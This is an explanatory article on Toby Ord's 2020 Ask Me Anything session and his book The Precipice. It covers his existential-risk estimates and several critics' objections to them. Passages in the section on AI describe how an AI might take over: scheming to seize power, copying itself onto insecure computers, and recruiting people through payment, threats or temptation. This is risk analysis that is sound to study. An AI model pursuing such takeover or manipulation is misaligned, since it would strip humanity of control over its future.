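# Toby Ord's 2020 Ask Me Anything on existential risk and how to help reduce it

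## What was asked in March 2020 and what Ord answered

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher who writes about existential risk, the danger that some catastrophe will permanently destroy humanity's prospects. In March 2020, when he was at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, he took questions on the subject in an "Ask Me Anything" session (AMA). The questions came from the online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Ord's earlier work on global health and poverty had led him to help start the movement and to found Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities.

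The occasion for the AMA was Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which argues that safeguarding humanity's future is the defining challenge of the present age. Humanity is about 200,000 years old and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so nearly all of human history could still lie ahead. But since the first atomic bomb, people have had the means to cut that history short, and their wisdom has grown far more slowly than their power. Ord calls this period the precipice. One of his examples is the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The political officer consented, which would have been enough on the three other submarines in the group, but B-59 happened to carry the commander of the whole flotilla, who refused.

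### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk of such an event. He sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape, which may be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form that has little or no value. A new dark age, however long and miserable, does not count if people eventually recover from it.

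In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves first tries a simpler definition, human extinction, but drops it, partly because humanity is bound to end at some point anyway. That definition also leaves out the collapse and the dystopia, which share the feature Ord cares about, the lack of a second chance. Although Ord's definition refers to humanity, he does not think only humans count. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that animals and any successors to our species matter as well. He puts humans in the definition because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons.

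Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come much later. He explained this in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a three-hour interview published two weeks before the AMA by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation of which he was a trustee. With an asteroid, that moment might be the last day on which a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked. With climate change, the point of no return could come centuries before the collapse. His reason for dating it this way is that people should attend to the time when they can still do something.

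Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years therefore covers more than everyone dying by 2120. It includes catastrophes whose deaths would come after the century ends, and dystopias that might involve no mass death at all. Such forecasts are hard to check, because humanity could pass a point of no return without noticing.

### The session

The AMA was recorded for an online conference because of the pandemic. The movement had called off its San Francisco conference, and EA Global (2020), the conference series, announced an online replacement for 21–22 March. Aaron Gertler, a moderator of the EA Forum, opened a thread from Ord's account, *AMA* (Gertler, 2020), asking users to post questions by 10 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 18 March, when Ord planned to record his replies. Users posted and voted on questions, and an interviewer then put a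 selection to Ord at the institute. The conference showed the recording, about half an hour long, on 21 March.

The thread contains questions and users' comments on them, but none of Ord's answers, which are in a separate transcript that Grimes (2020) published as *Toby Ord*. This arrangement meant that the people who had asked the questions could not follow up, and the interviewer mostly went straight on to the next question. Wiblin and Koehler challenged Ord much more in their interview, which is one reason it is often the better source for why he believes what he does.

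One user complained, with some justification, that the timing was awkward. The book had come out in Britain on 5 March but would not reach American shops until the 24th, six days after the deadline. A few people admitted that they had read only the opening and that the book might answer their question later on.

Ord answered eleven questions. The interviewer supplied the first and the other ten came from the thread.

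| Question | Ord's answer in brief |
|---|---|
| What should effective altruists know about the book? | The main text is for any interested reader; the notes and appendices, 49% of the book, go to the edge of the research |
| Which one idea would he give to committed longtermists? | Existential risk factors: things such as war between great powers that raise the risk from several causes at once |
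| Is this a "hinge of history"? | Probably, with a chance of about three in four |
| Would any actions obviously reduce existential risk? | Yes, among them renewing a nuclear arms treaty |
| Has EA neglected climate change? | Yes |
| Which book should more effective altruists read? | *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, then *Algorithms to Live By* |
| Is economic growth good or bad for the long-term future? | He did not know, and thought other work mattered more |
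| Does extinction risk come before other longtermist causes? | Yes, though he was not sure |
| If his life's work did harm, how would it? | By crowding out something better |
| What should a dozen of the best philosophers study? | Which moral issues matter most, and existential risk |
| What does he do in his free time? | He restores photographs of the Earth from the Apollo missions |

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A "hinge of history" would be a period with unusual influence over everything after it. Ord's figure of three in four is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability, and it depends on his account of the precipice being roughly right. He said he hoped it was wrong.

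Ord was more tentative than his book's title might suggest when comparing extinction with other longtermist causes. If existential risk matters because it affects the entire future, then anything else that affects the entire future could matter for the same reason, a point he credited the philosopher Nick Beckstead with first raising. Ord replied that people know of fewer such things, and that many of them can wait, because if somebody makes the same improvement a few years later, the world loses only those few years. Preventing extinction can't be delayed in this way. He still thought that people might have missed other important causes, and he wanted more people to look for them.

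When asked about doing harm, Ord said he thought the arguments for his work were fairly robust, so he was less worried that it would all turn out to be bad than that it would displace something better. For example, a very good book leaves the world worse off if it keeps an extremely good one from appearing. Before writing *The Precipice*, he spent some time finding out whether someone else should write it instead.

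### What he did not answer

The question with the most votes, with a score of 53 on Gertler's thread, was how likely humanity would be to recover from a catastrophe that killed 50%, 90% or 99% of the world's people. The half-hour session did not include it. The Forum appears to list the questions from the highest score down, and the first eleven on that list all went unanswered, though some of the votes may have come in after the recording. They included questions about s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), Pascal's mugging (a puzzle over whether a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should dominate a decision), the EA community's biggest mistake, and which change to government would best prepare Britain for a worse pandemic.

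Artificial intelligence is the more surprising gap, because Ord's book gives it the largest share of the total risk. At least four questions concerned it directly:

- whether the scarcity of peer-reviewed work linking the risk to current machine learning worried him (a score of 34, the second highest on display)
- which specific insights had made him more or less hopeful about aligning a superintelligence
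- what good progress on the problem would look like after five years
- how to get more philosophers working on AI safety

In the session itself AI came up only as one item in a list of risks.

One user asked for a delay or a second session and was told that Ord would also do a written AMA on the Forum later in 2020. The interviewer repeated this at the end of the recording. A search for that written AMA turns up nothing. Ord did appear at EAGxVirtual, another online conference, in June 2020. In March 2021 he took new questions from a thread also titled *AMA*, and EA Global (2021) posted the video of that session as *Toby Ord at EA Global*.

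### Could humanity recover from a collapse?

Ord came closest to answering the top question in the 80,000 Hours interview, when recovery from collapse came up during a discussion of nuclear war. He gave no probability of his own, but told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at about 10%, with very little information to go on. He said that because he was not an expert, he treated an unrecoverable collapse as a real possibility, but not a certainty.

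Ord leaned towards optimism. Civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, which he found very hard to reconcile with only a 10% chance of its coming back. The book describes separate agricultural revolutions in the Fertile Crescent, east Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and several parts of the Americas. He also pointed to the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse of civilisation. It is the closest historical case to the 50% death toll in the question, although it struck one continent much harder than the rest of the world.

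By "collapse", Ord meant a world with no civilisation anywhere, as it was 15,000 years ago, which is far worse than the fall of Rome. He considered such a collapse an existential catastrophe if the survivors were more likely to die out than to rebuild. Wiblin objected that there has been only one industrial revolution, and that some people think it depended on particular accidents of technology and politics. If a catastrophe knocked the world back to 1500, the fact that farming was invented repeatedly would be little reassurance. Ord called this a different approach and said it deserved more discussion, though writers at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy took it more seriously than he did.

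How long civilisation has lasted cannot settle the matter either. Ord roughly estimates how high the risk per century could be by dividing one by the number of centuries something has survived. Cities and writing have existed for about 50 centuries, so the risk of losing them could be as high as 2% a century. Industry has lasted about two centuries, so its risk could be as high as 50%, which rules out almost nothing.

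Using the book's figures, the 90% loss in the user's question would leave 700 million of seven billion people, and the 99% loss would leave 70 million. Han China had about 60 million people 2,000 years ago, which Ord puts at roughly ten times the world's forager population at its peak. Even a 99% loss would therefore leave far more people than there were when farming began, though that may still be too few to run a modern economy. Wiblin suggested that a world limited to a billion people might get stuck, with too few researchers and factories to advance. Ord replied that the world had already reached a certain level with a billion people, and that survivors would still understand many later technologies. He accepted that the worry must hold at some population size, such as ten people.

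Recovery also depends on what caused the collapse, not only on how many people survive. Ord agreed that a world emptied by extreme warming might differ in important ways from the one in which people first built cities. This somewhat weakens his best argument, which is that agriculture began repeatedly. Those beginnings all came after the last glacial period ended, about 12,000 years ago, and he told Wiblin and Koehler that this change seemed to be a precursor to civilisation. Humans had already lived without farming for most of their 200,000 years. The repeated beginnings are therefore good evidence that people will rebuild in a climate like the present one, but weaker evidence that they will in a climate wrecked by the catastrophe. Wiblin also pointed out that survivors would find much of the fossil fuel already gone, which Ord did not address. Ord did acknowledge that he might be analysing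 collapse at the wrong level, because a smaller collapse would be easier to recover from but could be so much more likely that it posed more of the total risk.

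## How Ord reached one in six

### Natural risk

Ord began with natural risk because it has a long track record. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and any natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet. If these had together carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the risk was almost certainly far lower. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would have been about 37%, which makes survival unremarkable. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this record suggests a natural risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century.

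*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019), gives a more careful calculation than this rule of thumb. It concludes that the risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 87,000 it would have had a 10% chance. A risk of 1 in 87,000 per year is about 1 in 870 per century, so this evidence alone allows a somewhat higher risk than Ord's rule of thumb. Counting the survival of the whole genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, lowers the limit about tenfold, to roughly 1 in 8,700 per century.

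Wiblin raised the worry that if there were thousands of planets with people on them, the survivors would always look back on an unbroken record and conclude that they were safe, however high the risk was. Ord's reply drew on a paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom about cosmic catastrophes. If the risk were high, few species would last 2,000 centuries, so almost everyone asking about it would be asking early in their species' history. The length of our survival is therefore still evidence against a high risk. Koehler objected that a much younger species might not have had time to become clever enough to ask. Ord agreed that this was a complication, and that some theories of how to reason about selection effects would cause trouble for parts of his book.

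Human-made risks have no comparable record, and a short record rules out very little, as the 50% ceiling for industrial society showed. Nuclear weapons were only 75 years old when the book came out. Even if they had carried a 50% risk per century, humanity would have had a 59% chance of lasting those 75 years. Ord stressed that this shows only that history cannot rule out high human-made risks, not that the risks are high. When Koehler pressed him, he added that surviving natural disasters might be slightly reassuring about human-made ones too, if people survived because they are resilient and not just because few large asteroids hit Earth.

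### The estimates

Ord's book puts his estimates for the next hundred years in a single table:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
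| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total human-made risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
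| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Ord distinguishes his own credences in the table from the scientific figures in the rest of the book, which he told Wiblin and colleagues are ones "you can stand by". For example, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption above the usual threshold of 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock is about 1 in 200 per century. Humanity has presumably lived through several such eruptions, so Ord's credence that one will cause an existential catastrophe this century is fifty times lower.

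Ord put the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, mainly because of what the science might have missed. The standard estimate when he wrote was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and scientists gave only a two-in-three chance that the true figure was in that range. If people add enough for one or two doublings, the warming could be from 1.5 to 9°C. Ord looked at models with up to about 20°C of warming, and large parts of the Earth still seemed habitable. He knew of no mechanism by which warming would destroy humanity. But people had nuclear weapons for almost forty years before anyone thought of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and he thought climate models could be missing something similar.

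Ord rated engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. Evolution favours germs that spread, and killing the host often hinders that, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult may be trying to kill as many people as possible. This is a good reason for a higher estimate, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300. He put little of the risk on research that makes germs more dangerous in order to study them, since the results are still close to the wild type. Natural pandemics are listed with the human-made risks because air travel and modern medicine have changed how dangerous they are, so the survival argument doesn't fully apply to them.

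Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to 0.3%, thirty times the natural risk. Engineered pandemics, AI and the two catch-all entries add up to 18.7%, about sixty times the risk from the first group. AI alone makes up more than half of the total.

The entries add up to 19%, a little more than one in six. If the risks are independent, the combined figure is 17.8%, because simple addition double-counts the cases in which two catastrophes would have happened. Ord says in the book that the numbers don't quite add up, partly because an exact sum would look falsely precise. He also expects the risks to be somewhat correlated, since a world that handles one badly will probably handle others badly too, and correlation lowers the total. At the extreme, if every catastrophe could only happen in the same unlucky worlds, the total would be no larger than the 10% for AI.

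### Business as usual

Ord's figure of one in six takes into account that people will probably act to reduce the risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his best guess if nobody changes course was about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, where people will probably take one out and could take out nearly both if they really tried. He suggested that one in three should perhaps be the headline figure, because it is closer to the amount of risk that people could remove.

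Koehler asked why he expected people to halve the risk. Ord answered that the two biggest dangers, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technologies that are still maturing. He said that as they grow more powerful, there will be near misses and other signs that are hard to ignore, and he thought the arguments would persuade most people once someone made them well. The one-in-six figure therefore includes forecasts about both politics and technology. Two people could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about the total because one has more faith in governments.

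Ord admitted that "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that the effort stays at its present level or that it keeps growing at its present rate. He preferred one in six as his main estimate because it is a probability with no such condition attached.

### Existential risk factors

Ord's pick for committed longtermists in the AMA was the idea of existential risk factors, which he borrowed from global health. Researchers there divide illness by disease, such as cancer or heart disease, but they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord wanted people to ask the same kind of question about existential risk. The size of a risk factor is the current total risk minus the total risk without that factor.

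His main example is war between great powers, which includes cold wars and the threat of war. He guessed that removing it for a century would cut existential risk by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than 150 times his figure for all natural risk and over five times his combined figure for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Ord complained to Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists tend to see someone working on asteroids as a fellow effective altruist, but not someone trying to calm relations between America and China.

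The tenth is a guess that Ord didn't derive from anything. But the comparison with natural risk doesn't depend much on his totals. If the total risk were ten times lower, at one in sixty, a tenth of it would still be about 17 times his figure for natural risk.

Risk factors overlap, so their sizes can add up to more than the total risk. Removing great-power war would also remove some of the harm that other factors do, so removing a second factor after it would reduce risk by less than removing that factor alone. Ord also worried that people would misuse the idea. Almost any good cause, including better schools, lowers existential risk a little, so someone who already wanted to work on schools could call it existential risk work. He feared that the field would then lose its focus on neglected problems.

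Ord guessed that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, on top of the 0.1% risk it poses directly. He was sceptical of stories in which two separate disasters strike together, because if each has a 1 in 100 chance, both will happen only 1 time in 10,000. If extreme warming had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and made an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic ten times as likely, it would add less than 1 in 20,000 to the total risk, using his figures. Climate change matters far more if it strains governments and makes them worse at handling the largest risks. Raising his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth would add 1.3 percentage points, slightly more than the top of his range for climate change. Ord acknowledged that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge were much more worried about climate change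 than he was, largely because of such indirect effects.

### How precise are the numbers?

In the table's caption, Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", but says it should give the right order of magnitude. Michael Aird, then working with Convergence Analysis, found this surprisingly confident. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird argued that even after ten years of study someone might not know the right order of magnitude for such numbers. The AI estimate could be a hundred times too high, though not a hundred times too low, since that would take it past 100%. Ord's confidence surprised Aird all the more because Ord had earlier argued that people should allow for errors in their own models.

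A commenter replied that Ord had mostly rounded to the nearest power of ten. Half a step on that scale is a factor of about 3.2, so "a factor of 3" and "the right order of magnitude" amount to the same claim. This may explain where the three comes from, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. A factor of three also leaves a wide range. The total would be about 6% if every entry were three times too high and about 47% if every entry were three times too low, assuming the risks are independent.

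Aird was also surprised by the two catch-all entries, "other" risks and unforeseen risks, which make up more than a quarter of the sum. "Other" risks cover dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord rated their combined danger at twenty times that of nuclear war. He had no method to describe for the unforeseen risks. When Wiblin asked how he had reached 1 in 30, Ord called it "very unclear" and said the question was roughly why it was so low.

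One of Aird's commenters, Tobias, thought such figures must be too high. He argued that if unknown dangers had a 3% chance of wiping everyone out, there should be many more disasters that kill a tenth of the population. Others answered that most of the danger comes from technologies that don't exist yet, so they couldn't have caused smaller disasters either. Ord had made a similar point about biotechnology to Wiblin and colleagues, saying that it is reassuring how few people have tried to cause mass death, but much less so if a thousand times as many people soon have the means. This seems right to me as a reply to Tobias, but it only removes an argument for a lower number and doesn't support 1 in 30.

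### Should such numbers guide policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) go further than Aird. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory that works. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

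Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record of forecasting ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore exaggerate small risks enormously for a whole career without anyone detecting it.

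Ord would accept part of this, since he told Wiblin and colleagues that nobody who read his book would be compelled to adopt his numbers. He published them because it seemed almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. Narayanan and Kapoor object when governments use such forecasts to restrict what people may do, because a government owes the public a justification. They have no objection to the forecasts in academic work or private decisions. So their argument has little force against a donor who uses Ord's table to choose a cause, but much more against a minister who uses it to ban something.

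Ord and his critics disagree more deeply about what probability to start from when there is little evidence. Ord prefers to start from whatever seems reasonable and adjust as evidence arrives, which he regards as ordinary Bayesian reasoning. He thinks it is a mistake to start with a tiny probability and make others prove that it should be higher. Koehler pointed out that Ord's approach could justify worrying about anything, since people are most uncertain about things they have never thought of. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone was not enough to justify worry, and said he would be much less concerned about AI without the specific arguments that it is dangerous.

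A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that also affects Ord's one-in-three figure. Climate researchers can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI has no clear equivalent because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Another reader noted that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. They answer that whoever wants the restrictions bears the burden of proof.

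### The optimizer's curse

A blogger who writes as titotal has argued that the act of ranking threats inflates the one at the top. When people estimate many things and make errors, the highest estimate is likely to be one where the error was upwards. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, built a simulation to see how large the effect could be:

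1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones rare. The smallest possible value is 1 in 10 million, and a threat ten times as likely has a hundredth of the probability density.
2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. About two-thirds of the time the estimate falls within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
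3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare that estimate with its true probability.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.6% chance of destroying humanity when its true probability was 0.00002%.

The result depends heavily on the number of threats and the size of the typical error. With ten threats, which is closer to the length of Ord's table, the median overestimate drops to about 1,000. titotal thinks 100 threats is fairer, because researchers must have dismissed many others before anyone drew up a list. Making the typical error ten times smaller cuts the overestimate by a factor of about 100.

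The commenter dan.pandori objected that these choices fully explain the result. The true probabilities mostly lie within a factor of 100 of each other, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude and so inevitably determine the ranking. titotal then tried smaller errors and a wider spread of true probabilities, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Correcting for even a 100-fold overestimate would lower Ord's AI figure to 1 in 1,000, the same as his figure for nuclear war.

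Jack_S, another commenter, made what seems the more serious objection, that the simulation leaves almost no room for a threat that really is large. With titotal's settings, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is only about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who starts from that assumption will conclude that a 10% estimate is a mistake, whatever the arguments for it. Jack_S added that several people identified AI as a danger independently, often long before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that evidence has since built up. titotal suspects instead that an early overestimate spread through a close-knit community. The simulation cannot show which of them is right, because nobody in it learns anything about the threats after making the first estimate.

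The curse is harder to dismiss when some estimates are much shakier than others. In another version, titotal made half the threats "grounded", with errors of about a factor of ten, and half "speculative", with errors of about a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and he has far less evidence about AI. titotal does not say Ord should reverse the order, because whether he should depends on how uncertain he is about each risk.

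The way a question is asked can also change the answer enormously. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they filled in a "1 in X" chance after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. These were members of the public answering quickly, whereas Ord had spent years on the subject, but the gap shows how easily such estimates can shift.

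Ord did not reply to titotal's post, but six years earlier he told Wiblin and colleagues that his AI figure was an average over a broad range of possible values. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02% should give a figure of about 10%. An average like this already allows for overestimates, and would need no further correction if the range and the weights within it were right. titotal argues that people get those wrong and that no one has a way to check.

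Ord also said that his largest figures are the most uncertain, so they could change the most with the least new evidence. Some of the smaller ones have already shifted. In his lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, as countries made progress on emissions and scientists came to think extreme warming less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

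## Why Ord put artificial intelligence at one in ten

Ord makes the full case in his chapter on AI, but he explains the number most briefly in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He gave about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years. If they do, he thought there was an 80% chance that humanity would remain in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing control. Half of 20% is 10%, the figure in his table.

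Ord based the 20% on a comparison between humans and other animals. He said that humans, rather than orangutans, decide what happens on Earth because humans are more intelligent and can communicate, learn from earlier generations and work in teams. Humans would lose that advantage to a machine that was better at these things.

Ord based the 50% partly on his own knowledge, since his first degree was in computer science and he had followed the field for years. He also said that the typical AI expert and the public both give about 50% for this century. For the 20%, he pointed to the people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, who were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. Those researchers know the problem best, but their views are weaker support than a survey of the whole field because people who already think alignment is hard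 are more likely to choose to work on it.

Koehler thought that 20% was a strong claim, because it meant people would bring about a disaster that nobody wanted. Ord agreed that the risk might be lower if the danger were obvious, because nobody would switch the machine on. But he didn't think this was much protection, because some planners had counted mutual destruction as a point in favour of nuclear weapons. He also expected the arguments about AI to stay uncertain, so one developer might put the risk at 50%, another at 20% and another at 2%, and the one who said 2% would go ahead.

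Ord also argued that software could seize power without a body. Hitler and Stalin each started as one man and came to control a large part of the world's military strength, mostly by getting other people to do things. An AI could copy itself onto millions of badly secured computers and then use payment, threats or temptation to get people to act for it. Ord imagined it building something like a huge criminal underworld with the power of a state.

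### What counts as "unaligned AI"

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI would cause extinction. An AI that had gone badly wrong might keep people alive, since they could be the most interesting thing within its reach. If humanity existed from then on only to serve the AI's goals, that would still be an existential catastrophe.

It is less clear which kinds of AI disaster are in the one in ten. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, listed five things that "unaligned AI" might include:

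- systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want, such as one that schemes to seize power
- systems that are trying, but make a catastrophic mistake
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator
- systems that follow the values people think they have, when those are not the values they would hold after reflection
- systems with no goals of their own that make the world more dangerous as a side effect, for instance by upsetting the nuclear balance

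Ord's book concentrates on a scheming AI system, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. But he also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over power to AI systems. Aird couldn't tell whether the 10% included these other risks, or whether Ord had left them out because he thought them negligible or because he had not estimated them. Ord's table includes exploding stars at one in a billion, so a risk he left out as negligible would have to be very small.

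Aird tentatively thought that none of the first four items was more important than the other three combined. If that's right and Ord's 10% covers only scheming machines, the total risk from AI is at least 20%. Ord's wording in the interview, about humanity staying in charge of its future, suggests that he would also count the slow slide. It's unclear whether he would count a dictator with an obedient AI, because some humans would still be in charge.

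### Who has to prove what

Ord objected, particularly in the case of AI, to starting from a tiny probability and waiting for proof. He told Wiblin and colleagues that, because AI researchers themselves expect machines to overtake people, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that humanity would then lose control was between 5% and 95%. Multiplying that range by his 50% gives a risk of 2.5% to 47.5%.

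Ord accepted that scepticism can be useful to science as an institution, because it stops researchers from filling the journals with false alarms. But he complained that people confuse this social rule with an estimate of what is true, which he thought called for a "realistic stance" rather than a sceptical one. He also thought that not knowing what advanced AI would look like was a fair objection to anyone claiming a 90% risk, and possibly a reason to wait before doing some of the research.

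Ord said that a 2% risk from AI was "not all that different" from 10% and wouldn't change much about what people should do. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks AI needs no attention. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he similarly argued that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

The difference matters more for his table. At 2%, AI would rank below engineered pandemics (3.3%), and the total for all risks would drop from about one in six to about one in ten. Anyone using the table to choose between causes would get a different answer. If the chance of creating such a machine is 50%, a total risk of 2% also implies only a 4% chance of losing control to it, just outside the range Ord called reasonable.

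### A critic's estimate, 200 times lower

James Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, an essay on the EA Forum, put the risk from AI at 1 in 2,000. He multiplied four probabilities:

| Step | Fodor's estimate |
|---|---|
| People develop AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything within a century | 50% |
| It gains the power to take over | 10% |
| It has a reason to take over | 10% |
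| It wipes humanity out or keeps control for good | 10% |

Fodor criticised Ord's use of expert surveys because AI researchers had been far too optimistic in the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s, and their training doesn't teach them to predict how a technology will develop. Their answers also depended on the wording. For respondents asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the halfway point was 2061. For a smaller group asked about every *occupation*, it was 2138, which is beyond Ord's hundred-year period. Fodor also thought that the methods of the time, which could master Atari games, had deep limits that only new ideas would overcome.

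A commenter replied that AI experts were still the best people to ask, and that not knowing when advanced AI will arrive is no reason to think the risk is low. The commenter also predicted that within five years AI would work well on problems with no clear measure of success, one of the obstacles on Fodor's list. In 2023 the commenter added a note that systems like ChatGPT already did. Despite his criticism, Fodor gave the same 50% as Ord, so the whole 200-fold gap between their estimates comes from what they expect to happen afterwards.

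Fodor argued that intelligence isn't what makes people powerful. Humans have been about equally clever for 10,000 years, while their power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Hitler and Stalin were far from the greatest minds of their generation. They took over existing parties and governments and made people loyal or afraid, which Fodor thought would be hard for a machine without a body. The commenter replied, during the first year of Covid, that plenty of people were managing their social lives through a laptop screen. The commenter added that if something other than intelligence lets an agent dominate the world, future AI may be superhuman at that too.

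Fodor said that Ord had assumed an AI would try to get as much reward as it could, but that it might instead settle for what is good enough, as people often do. He also thought that engineers might well copy a human brain in software before they built general intelligence any other way, and that such a copy could learn its values much as a child does.

Two commenters who both took the risk seriously disagreed about how to answer this. One argued that safety work is necessary because a perfect optimiser with a fixed, written-down goal would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The other replied that no real training process comes close to perfect optimisation, and compared the argument to warning against bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole. This commenter worried instead that training might give a system goals that nobody had intended. The disagreement among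 Ord's allies about why an AI would seek power counts in Fodor's favour, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 10%.

Fodor's last step is the weakest. He argued that an AI's values could change over time, as people's do, so its rule might not be permanent. The commenter thought it very unlikely that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later change its values, and put the chance of permanence at 99%. Changing only that number raises Fodor's total from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 200. The commenter's own total was about 8%, mostly because they allowed for many AI systems seizing power together.

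Splitting an estimate into steps makes it easier to criticise, and Fodor complained that Ord's book did not explain where its numbers came from. But the number of steps can also affect the answer. Ord's 20% is equivalent to giving each of Fodor's last three steps a probability of about 58%. A reader will therefore agree with Ord if they think each step is slightly more likely than not, but with Fodor if they consider each one "unlikely".

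### Would superforecasters give a lower figure?

One of the questions Ord didn't answer on Gertler's thread was about superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. A user asked whether a panel of them, after hearing all the arguments, would end up closer to the philosopher William MacAskill, who put existential risk this century below 1%, than to Ord's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The user also asked whether, if so, everyone else should defer to the panel.

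A superforecaster, Davidmanheim, replied that he wouldn't find this very useful. Superforecasters are good at adjusting to concrete evidence, but he was much less sure that they judge arguments better than other educated people. He also thought the institute was an odd comparison, because the people who try to work there already find existential risk urgent. He would have preferred to ask students who had just taken a course on the subject.

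The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to the user's experiment in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts make forecasts alone, then discuss them in teams and try to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes and 0.38% from AI. The median expert gave 6% from all causes, and the AI specialists gave 3% from AI. The superforecasters' estimates did come out closer to MacAskill's, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

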